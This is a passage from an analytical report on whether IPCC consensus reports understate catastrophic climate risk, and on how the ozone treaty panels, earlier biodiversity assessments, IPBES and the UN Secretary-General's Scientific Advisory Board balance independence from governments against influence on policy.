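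Governments would have to adopt any of these rules themselves, probably by consensus. They could do so through the review of principles and procedures that the panel is supposed to conduct every five years. The IPCC (2026) reported that the panel discussed the latest review in Bangkok. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the dispute over the timetable carried over into that discussion too.

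## Do consensus reports understate catastrophic climate risks?

The IPCC has understated some dangers, most clearly sea level rise. Its projections of warming have been more accurate, and its reports on impacts rely heavily on an emissions scenario that many researchers now consider too pessimistic. The IPCC has written little about whether climate change could kill a large share of humanity.

A report can understate climate risks because scientists are reluctant to make alarming claims, because authors leave out whatever they cannot agree on, or because governments press for softer wording, as they did over fossil fuels in the sixth assessment. Removing governments' influence over the text would address only the last of these causes.

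### The least-drama hypothesis

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), proposed that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. Such a scientist would question a forecast of one metre of sea-level rise more closely than an equally well-supported forecast of 20 centimetres. This habit would produce mostly underestimates, whereas an ordinary fear of being wrong would produce errors in both directions.

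The argument that consensus reports understate climate risks is based mainly on comparing old IPCC projections with later measurements. The 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than in any of the models behind the 2007 report. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

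Temperature projections have a better record. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison by Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the world had warmed less than the 1990 report projected and about as much as the next three reports, taken together, had projected. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, wrote for the fact-checking site Science Feedback that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

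Many of the clearest underestimates involve ice. Scientists had poor models of how ice sheets flow and break up, so missing knowledge could explain these errors just as well as caution. Brysse and colleagues also noted that carbon dioxide emissions were following the highest scenarios, and thought this fitted the pattern of underestimation. That evidence is weaker now, because many researchers consider the highest scenario implausible. They acknowledged that they had examined only a small share of all climate projections and that each error could have several causes.

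Interviews and historical cases give more direct evidence of caution. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published figures. If accurate, this is strong evidence of understatement, but it is one person's account of what others thought.

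Political attacks cannot fully explain such caution. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because they distrusted sudden, dramatic causes, even though no industry or government cared about the answer.

Distrust of extreme results is sometimes justified, though. Brysse and colleagues noted that the 2007 report gave little weight to an experiment with simplified climate models that had estimated a nearly 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 8°C. The sixth assessment later put the very likely range for this warming at 2°C to 5°C, so setting the result aside seems to have done little harm.

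### Antarctic ice in the 2007 report

The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres if it disintegrated, over a period of centuries to millennia. The IPCC's 2001 report had expressed a consensus on its future, relying on computer models. Scientists then observed parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors of the 2007 report had at least four options:

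1. Use the models anyway and explain their faults.
2. Publish several rough estimates from simpler methods and discuss how credible each one was.
3. Leave out faster ice flow and describe the resulting figures as a probable lower bound.
4. Leave it out and make no attempt to forecast it.

The IPCC report projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, assuming that the ice would keep flowing at roughly its recent rate. The authors chose to leave out faster ice flow, the process most likely to increase the rise. They explained the omission and wrote that there was "no consensus" on Antarctica's long-term future. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. A city engineer who looked only at the IPCC's range could have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

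O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to investigate why the earlier consensus had collapsed. New observations were part of the reason. The researchers also blamed the way the IPCC selected people for the writing groups and the way those people worked together, which made it too difficult to agree on a range of possible futures. (Oppenheimer was not a neutral observer, since he had publicly criticised the omission in 2007.)

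The need for agreement seems to explain this case better than individual timidity does, because some scientists published much higher figures under their own names. Brysse and colleagues also suspected that the least-drama tendency is stronger in groups.

Several of the IPCC authors defended the decision as the best judgement they could make at the time. The simpler methods were new, and papers describing them had missed the report's deadline. Later research has not settled the question. *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) added the splitting of floating ice shelves by meltwater and the collapse of tall ice cliffs to its projections. These processes could greatly increase sea-level rise after 2050 if emissions stay high. But *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (SciTechDaily, 2024)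 reports that a Dartmouth-led team found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century highly unlikely.

The authors therefore had good reason to avoid a single figure for the ice. But they could have published several estimates and stated their confidence in each, which would have helped readers more than leaving the process out.

### How an omission changes the answer

An invented example shows how much one missing outcome can matter. Suppose a hazard has three possible outcomes, with losses measured in any unit.

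| Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 9% | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The expected loss is the sum of the last column, 11.8, and the worst outcome makes up about 85 per cent of it. Suppose a panel's authors agree on the first two rows but not on the third, because some put its chance at 0.1 per cent and others at 3 per cent. If they leave out the third row, the expected loss falls to 1.8. Readers who rely on that figure in effect treat the chance of the worst outcome as zero, which none of the authors believes.

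Overstating the chance of the worst outcome can distort the expected loss just as badly. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the worst outcome adds only 0.1 to the expected loss, and a panel that used 1 per cent would overstate the total about sixfold. When estimates differ this much, the panel should publish the range and the reasons for it.

### What "likely" means in an IPCC report

The IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, known as calibrated language. These are the main terms for likelihood:

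| Term | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to how good and how consistent the evidence is. The two scales help readers tell whether an alarming finding is well supported or doubtful.

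The vocabulary has drawbacks for describing catastrophic risks. "Unlikely" can describe a 20 per cent chance that a flood destroys a city, which most engineers would consider far too high. A "likely" range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it. Evidence about catastrophes is sparse and disputed, so findings about them usually get a low confidence rating. Authors who fill a short summary with their most secure findings will tend to leave these out.

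The sixth assessment dealt with this problem more directly. Its 2021 report on climate science had a category for "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes. The summary stated that ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation and warming well above the very likely range could not be ruled out and belonged in any assessment of risk. Under very high emissions, the report projected a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, but added with low confidence that a rise approaching two metres was possible. The higher figure drew partly on a survey of ice-sheet experts and on a model in which ice cliffs collapse.

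The 2007 authors had declined to give such a figure. Governments approved the 2021 summary line by line, so neither consensus nor government approval necessarily keeps extreme outcomes out of a report.

### "Climate Endgame" and the neglect of high warming

The 2021 statements concern ice, oceans and temperature, and do not estimate how many people might die or whether states might collapse. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had neglected these questions. Its lead author, Luke Kemp, worked at a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. The paper defined a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a quarter of humanity, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

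Kemp and colleagues described several ways warming might lead to such losses. It could help start wars or spread disease, or several smaller stresses could combine until food, trade and government failed together. It could also make it harder to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. They cited an estimate for the four largest maize-producing regions, which grow 87 per cent of the world's maize. The annual chance of losing more than a tenth of production there rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. This suggests harm could grow much faster than temperature, although a lost harvest leads to mass death only if food stores, trade and aid fail too.

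Kemp and colleagues cited a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict. They attributed this lack of attention to the Paris Agreement's targets, climate scientists' habit of erring on the side of least drama, and the IPCC's consensus procedures. They added that complex risks are harder to study. They asked the IPCC for a special report, a volume on a single topic, about catastrophic climate change, which none of its 14 special reports had covered. They hoped it would prompt research, as the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming had done.

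Part of their evidence came from a count of temperatures in IPCC reports. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), including Kemp, searched the fifth assessment's three main reports and the later special reports for every temperature written in the form "3°C". They compared these mentions with published estimates of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, up from just above 410 at the time. Warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but made up just over 10 per cent of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10 per cent probability and made up less than 1 per cent of the mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because of the special report on that target.

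The method is crude. The search counted local temperatures as well as global ones, and two of the three mentions of 8°C in the report on impacts concerned local warming in the Arctic and the best temperature for salmon. The reports therefore discussed high global warming even less than the count suggests. However, the choice of 700 parts per million makes the gap look larger. Jehn and colleagues expected governments' stated policies to lead to about 550 parts per million, and at that level the gap was smaller but still present.

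A follow-up study, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn et al., 2022), found that the first four assessments paid roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C, while the fifth and sixth concentrated on lower temperatures. Governments had by then adopted 2°C and later 1.5°C as goals, so the change may simply mean that the IPCC was answering the questions governments had asked. If so, the reports became more relevant to negotiators but covered risk less completely.

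### Evidence that the reports overstate the danger

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted mentions of scenarios instead of temperatures and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. About half of the mentions in the last two reports on impacts were of RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, which assume very high emissions and lead to more than 4°C of warming by 2100. Burgess and colleagues preferred a middle scenario as a plausible upper end, with a very likely warming range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C. They expected most countries to keep getting richer even with that much warming.

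Both counts can be right, because a study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 adds to the scenario count even if 4°C never appears in it. Such a study also may not cover famine or war. The reports seem to contain a lot about ordinary damage in an extreme climate and very little about how societies might collapse.

Kemp and his co-authors made a similar point in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022). They added that moderate emissions could still cause high warming if natural feedbacks were strong, and that even modest warming could be catastrophic for fragile societies. They imagined five stages between emissions and disaster, each with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance that at least one goes wrong. They chose the 99 per cent figure for illustration, so the 5 per cent is not an estimate of the actual risk.

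More recent evidence suggests that IPCC summaries make the chapters' findings sound worse. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six assessments and from newspapers. They found that the Summaries for Policymakers made climate change sound more severe than the longer technical summaries did, and that newspapers made it sound more severe still. Both stayed within the scientific ranges the IPCC accepted, but mainly emphasised the larger effects in them.

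This counts against the idea that governments and authors generally tone down the science when they write the summaries, but it does not test whether the technical text was itself too mild. For example, a 2007 summary that stressed 59 centimetres of sea level rise rather than 18 would have scored as more severe than its source but still left out faster ice flow.

Worst-case scenarios can also do harm if people mistake them for forecasts. Burgess and colleagues pointed out that exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried that a research agenda on catastrophe could make people feel hopeless and do nothing. Kemp and colleagues replied that research on nuclear winter had strengthened the movement for disarmament.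 Each side chose examples that supported its view, and none of them shows what effect an IPCC report on catastrophe would have.

The argument over emissions scenarios had political consequences in 2026, when climate modellers published a new set that moved away from the most extreme scenario. President Trump claimed that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong, according to *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, an article by the campaign group Media Matters. The article also attributed the revision to the IPCC. The IPCC explained in May that the paper presenting the new scenarios was not an IPCC paper and that it does not own the scenarios it assesses.

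The IPCC does not say how likely its scenarios are, which makes them easier to misread. Pielke argues in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the panel wrongly treated scenarios as a spread of likely futures and then left the context out of its summaries. A worst case would be harder to misuse if authors stated its assumptions and roughly how likely they thought it was.

### What became of the request for a special report

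Governments considered a narrower version of the idea. Before their first planning session for the seventh assessment, they proposed special reports. The secretariat sorted the proposals into four groups, one covering irreversible change and tipping points, according to Third World Network (2024). A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system such as an ice sheet reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly.

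Argentina, Spain, Uruguay and Tanzania were among the countries that supported the topic in Istanbul in January 2024, though some of them wanted to combine it with loss and damage, the harm that countries cannot adapt to. Others preferred different topics. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) shows that the agreed plan included only one special report, on cities, which the panel had already promised in 2016. Governments turned down every new topic, so the decision is weak evidence that they wanted to avoid the subject of catastrophe in particular.

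Supporters then sought an expert meeting on the subject, but governments put off that decision in Hangzhou in February 2025, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. The meeting eventually took place in Paris that November, with the World Climate Research Programme as co-sponsor, and led to WMO's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026). A workshop report can guide authors, but it lacks the standing of an IPCC assessment. (The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has also published a brief on tipping points.)

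The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026) devotes a full chapter of the seventh assessment's report on physical climate science, Chapter 8, to abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points. The chapter will cover what could trigger these events, whether they are reversible, how one could set off another, and which early warning signs to look for.

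Chapter 8 provides a substantial part of what Kemp and colleagues wanted, but it covers the Earth system, so deaths, wars and failing states fall outside it. A special report would also have had its own Summary for Policymakers, whereas Chapter 8's findings will have to share the space in one with those of nine other chapters.

### Alternatives to consensus

Authors who cannot agree on a number can still report their disagreement usefully, for example through structured expert elicitation. The organisers privately ask each expert for a low, a middle and a high estimate of a quantity such as sea-level rise by 2100. Some organisers first test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The organisers then publish the combined estimate and the spread of the experts' estimates.

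The spread of estimates matters because some users can tolerate more risk than others. The owner of a beach café can plan for the middle estimate, but the operator of a coastal nuclear plant should look at the highest credible one. Kemp and colleagues recommended expert elicitation for catastrophic risks, together with a set of standard disaster scenarios that different research teams could use.

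Expert elicitation handles disagreement better than shared caution. If every expert lowers their estimate out of caution, the combined estimate will also be too low. The result also depends on which experts the organisers invite, and answering test questions well does not prove that an expert can judge an unprecedented event.

Publishing dissent requires less procedure, and both the National Research Council's standard and the IPCC's own rules already provide for it. In 2007, the IPCC authors could have written that some of them expected ice loss to raise sea level much more, and explained why, instead of reporting only that there was no consensus.

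Governments and companies could exploit such passages. An oil-exporting country would quote the lowest estimate, a small island state would quote the highest, and a company might present one dissenter's view as equal in weight to that of fifty colleagues. The IPCC could limit this by requiring dissenters to set out their evidence and by stating how many authors held each view.

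## Have assessments without government approval of the text done better?

The ozone treaty's panels have probably influenced policy more than any other UN science advisers, and governments do not approve their reports. But governments did not approve the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 either, and it had very little effect, so freedom from approval is not enough to make advice influential. Approval does not seem to prevent influence either, since IPBES, the biodiversity platform that governments created in 2012, has been influential even though governments approve its text.

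### The three ozone panels

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and to freeze consumption of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. The treaty also set up expert panels to report on the problem.

The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the science, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the harm from ozone loss, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers replacements for the chemicals that cause it. Hundreds of scientists prepare the scientific panel's main report every three or four years, according to *Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP)*, a page from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

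Governments endorse the panels' co-chairs, who recruit most of the other experts. Governments also set many of the panels' questions. In November 2026 they asked the scientific panel for more analysis of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, because atmospheric measurements do not match the emissions countries report, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

A question can also fail to reach the panels. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed that they study nitrous oxide further, arguing that the gas was the last ozone-depleting substance the treaty did not control. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), Lesotho withdrew the proposal during the meeting but said it might try again. The scientific panel can still discuss nitrous oxide in its regular reports.

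Governments do not vote on the answers. The schedule for the 2026 assessment, published by the US oceans and atmosphere agency NOAA, includes two rounds of outside review and a five-day meeting in Geneva to review the executive summary, but no session for governments to approve it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel's *MOP37 EEAP high level segment* describes a similar process, in which the panel reviews its own drafts, draws up a list of outside reviewers and shares drafts with the other panels.

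The panels still depend on governments in other ways. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists four co-chairs for the scientific panel, two of whom work for US federal agencies (NOAA and NASA). Governments also pay for their own scientists to take part. A large contributor could therefore weaken the panel by withdrawing its staff, as the United States did to one of the IPCC's working groups.

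The scientific panel found a useful way to present policy options without recommending one. Bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine does, atom for atom, so adding up the two gases would mislead readers. The panel instead calculates what it calls effective equivalent stratospheric chlorine, which in simplified form is:

effective chlorine = chlorine + (60 × bromine)

Suppose the air contains 3,000 parts per trillion of chlorine and 20 of bromine. If each part of bromine counts as 60 parts of chlorine, the effective total is 4,200, and removing 5 parts of bromine would reduce it as much as removing 300 parts of chlorine. The panel could then draw a curve for each proposed set of controls, showing when the total would fall below a chosen threshold, and leave governments to choose among the sets. The National Research Council thought this helped the panel avoid political trouble over uncertainty.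 The Council also found that the three panels had never treated uncertainty consistently.

### Engineers from the regulated industries

The technology panel deliberately recruited people with a financial conflict of interest, contrary to the usual rule for expert committees, because the firms that made and used CFCs knew the most about how to replace those chemicals.

Its organisers brought together senior engineers from companies with the same problem, such as how to make insulating foam without CFCs. The groups met in confidence, their employers paid for their time, and nobody outside reviewed the results. Instead, the organisers relied on members with overlapping knowledge and competing interests to catch each other's self-serving claims. If one foam maker said that no substitute insulated well enough, a rival that had tested substitutes could contradict it. The groups nearly always agreed,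 and they published the dissenting view when they did not.

The National Research Council considered this a conspicuous success. The engineers gave governments good advice about which replacements worked, solved technical problems and spread the solutions through their industries. But the council thought the early results depended on a precise match between what companies wanted to know and what governments needed to decide. As the remaining questions became less interesting to industry, it became harder to recruit enough experts. The panel had also left costs out of its early judgements about technology because it assumed innovation would soon bring them down, which advisers on other subjects can't always assume.

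Disputes over methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil, strained the arrangement. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 except for uses with no feasible alternative, and a committee under the technology panel judged the requests for exemptions. The United States wanted large exemptions for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Critics questioned some committee members' ties to growers and pesticide companies, while governments seeking exemptions complained that the committee did not explain its decisions well enough. Governments failed to agree on the exemptions in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004.

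They revised the committee's working procedures later in 2004. In 2012 they adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for the whole technology panel, under which members must disclose their interests and may have to withdraw from a discussion. The disclosures are public, whereas the IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential. Public disclosure matters more for the technology panel because it keeps people with conflicts of interest as members, and others need to know what those members stand to gain.

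Some of the opposition had little to do with conflicts of interest. In 2007 the National Research Council wrote that the panel had succeeded for so long that it faced a "backlash from those seeking to reimpose political control". Governments can exert that control without editing a report, because they decide how the panel is organised and how often it reports. In November 2026 they restructured one of its committees, told two others to report only every two years, and cut back some in-person technical meetings. The stated aim was to save money, and nothing suggests that governments were punishing the panel for its findings.

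The sharpest recent dispute was over the size of the treaty's fund, which helps developing countries pay to replace the chemicals. The technology panel estimates how much the fund needs, and in May 2026 it put the figure for 2027–29 at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist" and Australia pointed out that the previous round had raised far more than countries needed. China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the needs the panel identified. The panel conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 more countries would ratify the treaty's latest amendment.

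Governments asked for a supplementary report and in November settled on $695 million, between 40 and 54 per cent of the panel's first estimate. Nearly half of the money was left over from the previous round. Donors had an interest in a low figure and recipients in a high one, so the result is not evidence that the panel was wrong. It does show how governments treat advice they do not have to approve, since they left the panel's estimate alone and agreed on a smaller sum.

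### From the 1989 reports to a ban

The panels' first reports, in 1989, give the clearest case of findings that preceded tighter controls. The scientific panel confirmed that CFCs and similar chemicals caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and warned that chlorine would keep building up even if every country carried out the cuts agreed in 1987. Countries would have to eliminate CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to return the ozone layer over Antarctica to roughly its natural state. The technology panel concluded that countries could cut the CFCs already subject to controls by about 95 per cent by 2000.

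Governments agreed in London in June 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, with developed countries to finish by 2000. They added ten more CFCs to the treaty, along with carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and created a fund for developing countries. Two years later in Copenhagen, they brought the deadlines forward and added more chemicals.

The push to phase out CFCs began before the panels reported. Du Pont, the largest producer, promised in March 1988 to stop making them, after a NASA-led review found that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. European governments called for a full phase-out in March 1989. Some governments would probably have pushed for a ban in London without the reports. The panels' influence is easier to see in which chemicals the treaty covered. Governments added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, which were not in the 1987 treaty,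 after the scientific panel named them.

The treaty's executive secretary says countries have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of December.

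The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica, and said the long-term recovery was still on track. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

A gap in the treaty is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Companies may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, because governments assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that industrial emissions are delaying the recovery. Governments had put off a decision on feedstocks in November 2025.

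### How much credit does the design deserve?

The ozone problem was unusually easy to solve. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and Du Pont made about a quarter. They could profit from developing substitutes, and US industry supported international controls before the 1987 treaty. Scientists could also check progress by measuring the air, so no country could hide a large increase in emissions for long.

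The main scientific argument was also settled early. Du Pont and the governments negotiating in Montreal already had an authoritative international assessment, which hundreds of scientists had completed in 1985. The National Research Council credits the assessment with breaking ten years of political deadlock. The treaty's panels did not yet exist, so their design cannot explain that success.

Comparing the three panels is more revealing, because they served the same governments under the same treaty and none needed approval for its text. The science and technology panels had a large influence on decisions, but the National Research Council found no evidence that the substance of the effects panel's work had ever mattered in policy debates. Governments had apparently accepted that losing ozone was harmful, so the effects panel's findings did not bear on a choice they still had to make. They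 needed to know how fast ozone was disappearing and what could replace CFCs.

Independence from government approval probably helped the scientific panel. Its leaders could press reluctant colleagues to give an overall judgement, sometimes one that went beyond what journals had published. That would be harder if delegates could question every sentence that lacked a citation. The technology panel's engineers might also have been less frank about their products if they had expected governments to negotiate over the text. No ozone panel has ever needed government approval, so neither point is based on a comparison with one that did.

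### The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995

The biodiversity treaty of 1992 had no scientific assessment behind it, so the UN Environment Programme organised one. The Global Biodiversity Assessment followed the IPCC's procedures for choosing experts, and 1,100 scientists and other specialists helped write or review it. Scientists valued it as a thorough account of what they knew. The treaty's members, who had not asked for it, did not use it in their work.

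The authors did not involve the members while writing and gave them a finished report whose summary alone ran to 56 pages. The report did not analyse policies or relate its evidence to any decision, and it described the world as a whole, although most conservation decisions are national or regional. Experts in developing countries also complained that it neglected their concerns about ownership, such as Western patents on products from basmati rice and the neem tree. The National Research Council thought tension was likely when an independent group of scientists advised governments on a subject where property rights mattered so much.

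The organisers were also short of money. They had a small staff in Nairobi and could afford few meetings. They printed 2,000 copies of the report and 4,000 of the summary, put neither on the web, and never produced the version they had planned for general readers.

The 1985 ozone assessment, like the biodiversity assessment, had no treaty mandate, and it did not even have an executive summary. It still reached governments, partly because several of their own agencies had sponsored it and partly because negotiators were already arguing about the question it answered. The usual lesson is that experts need a mandate from their users, and the lack of one probably did hurt the biodiversity assessment. But a mandate alone might not have been enough for a report that was so long and so far removed from the decisions governments faced.

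### A board of users and scientists

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment (2001–2005) tried to correct these faults without giving governments control of the text. In 2002, the National Research Council described it as an alternative to the IPCC, designed to keep the advice independent.

The board of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment included representatives of the treaties on biodiversity, desertification and wetlands, of UN agencies, and of businesses, campaigning organisations and indigenous peoples, as well as scientists. The board members who would use the assessment helped decide what it should cover. About 1,360 experts from 95 countries then carried it out. Governments could comment on the drafts, but no assembly of governments voted on the wording.

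The assessment examined what people get from nature, such as food, clean water, and protection from floods, which it called ecosystem services. It concluded that 15 of the 24 services it studied were in decline or being used unsustainably. The term "ecosystem services" spread quickly through research and environmental policy, partly because it gave finance ministries a reason to care about wetlands and forests.

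An independent evaluation for the UN Environment Programme in 2006 praised the assessment's science but found little evidence of a significant direct impact on policy, especially in developing countries. The evaluation took place only a year after publication, which is too soon to judge a report of this kind. But the board had no permanent successor to update the findings or answer governments' follow-up questions. Giving a treaty's secretariat a seat on the board also did not commit the treaty's members to anything.

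### Why governments created IPBES

France proposed a permanent body on biodiversity in 2005, and negotiations lasted until 2012. Many scientists wanted an equivalent of the IPCC to keep governments' attention on the subject. Some developing countries feared that experts from rich countries would dominate the body and that its findings would limit how they used their forests and farmland. An intergovernmental design answered both concerns, since governments would own the results and every member would have a say.

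The plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) approves summaries line by line, as the IPCC's does. IPBES gives governments even more influence than the IPCC does over who writes the reports. A panel of 25 experts, five from each UN region, chooses the authors, but IPBES rules say that no more than a fifth of them should be nominated by organisations other than governments. IPBES also has duties that the IPCC lacks, including training and help for policymakers, and it draws on indigenous and local knowledge.

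The first dispute over IPBES's independence concerned companies. In 2014 Axel Hochkirch and two other scientists complained in *Nature* that employees of the pesticide makers Bayer and Syngenta were helping to write an assessment of pollinators. Pesticides are one of the main suspected causes of the decline in bees. IPBES replied that industry scientists had relevant knowledge and served as individuals. The ozone treaty's engineers had served in much the same way, but a chemical company could make money by helping to replace CFCs, while a pesticide maker had little to gain from finding that its products killed bees. IPBES adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in January 2015 and published the assessment the next year.

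Governments approved two strong statements in the summary of IPBES's 2019 global assessment: that around a million species faced extinction, and that a sustainable economy would have to move away from the current focus on economic growth. The approved text does not show what they removed, and nobody seems to have studied IPBES drafts as closely as researchers have studied the IPCC's.

An external review, also in 2019, found that the assessments were credible but that IPBES had done much less to help governments use them. Evidence of influence has since improved. In December 2022 the biodiversity treaty's members agreed to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030, and their agreement cites the 2019 assessment as evidence that nature is in decline. They had declined to endorse the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The citation does not prove that governments would have decided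 differently without the report, and they may not act on the new target, having fully met none of the twenty biodiversity targets they set for 2020.

Ownership of the text did not keep every government committed to the IPCC and IPBES. A January 2026 memorandum ordered the United States out of both.

### Too many explanations for four cases

| Assessment | Did its users ask for it? | Do governments approve the summary? | What else mattered | Effect on policy |
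|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | Yes, in the treaty | No | Few producers, available substitutes | Large, with repeated tightening of controls |
| Global Biodiversity Assessment | No | No | Small budget, very long report | Very small |
| Millennium Ecosystem Assessment | Yes, through its board | No | No permanent body to follow up | New vocabulary, little direct effect at first |
| IPBES | Yes | Yes | Permanent body, new targets under negotiation | Cited in the 2022 agreement, results uncertain |

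The table fits several theories equally well. It offers some support for both independence (the ozone panels) and government ownership (IPBES). It also supports the case for a mandate, since the three assessments that users had asked for all had more influence than the one they had not. But that one also had the smallest budget relative to its task, which could also explain the difference.

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes to an assessment's influence. Suppose influence depends on five conditions, each either present or absent: a mandate, freedom from government approval, few producers, available substitutes and enough money. These conditions can combine in 32 ways. Even if each one simply added a fixed amount of influence, a researcher would have to estimate six numbers from four results, one for each condition and one for the starting level. Many different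 sets of numbers would fit perfectly. If the ozone panels scored 9 out of 10 and the Global Biodiversity Assessment scored 1, the eight-point difference could come from the mandate, the small number of producers, or any mixture of the conditions on which they differ.

Good leadership is another common explanation, and the cases offer slightly better evidence on it. Robert Watson, a British atmospheric chemist, led the 1985 ozone assessment and later co-chaired the ozone treaty's scientific panel. He also chaired the Global Biodiversity Assessment, co-chaired the board of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment and chaired IPBES from 2016 to 2019. His assessments ranged from decisive to almost unread, so an able leader was not enough to make an assessment influential.

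The closest thing to a test of government approval is the change from the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment to IPBES, which cover the same subject and share many scientists. But approval arrived along with a permanent secretariat, regular meetings of governments and a new round of negotiations over targets, any of which could explain why IPBES got more attention. To separate their effects, governments would have to change one rule at a time. For example, IPBES could publish some of its shorter reports with approval and others without, chosen at random, and researchers could count how often negotiators relied on each kind, but governments that value their say over the text would have little reason to agree.

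## How independent and influential is the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board?

Governments have no vote on what the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board publishes, but the board depends on the Secretary-General, who appoints it, helps set its priorities and houses its staff in his office. Its short briefs have warned about several catastrophic risks, but there is no public evidence that any brief has changed a decision.

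### The first board and its replacement

Ban Ki-moon created the first Scientific Advisory Board in 2014 to advise the UN system on science and technology for sustainable development. Irina Bokova, the head of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, chaired it. According to IISD (2016), the board's summary report of September 2016 urged all countries to invest more in science and decision-makers to value it more highly. Few people at the UN would have disagreed with this advice, but it was too general for officials to act on.

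Ban left office a few months later. According to Research Professional News, António Guterres's office quietly disbanded the 26-member board after almost a year of uncertainty about its future. Guterres's spokesman thanked the members and said the Secretary-General would look into a new panel that reflected his own priorities.

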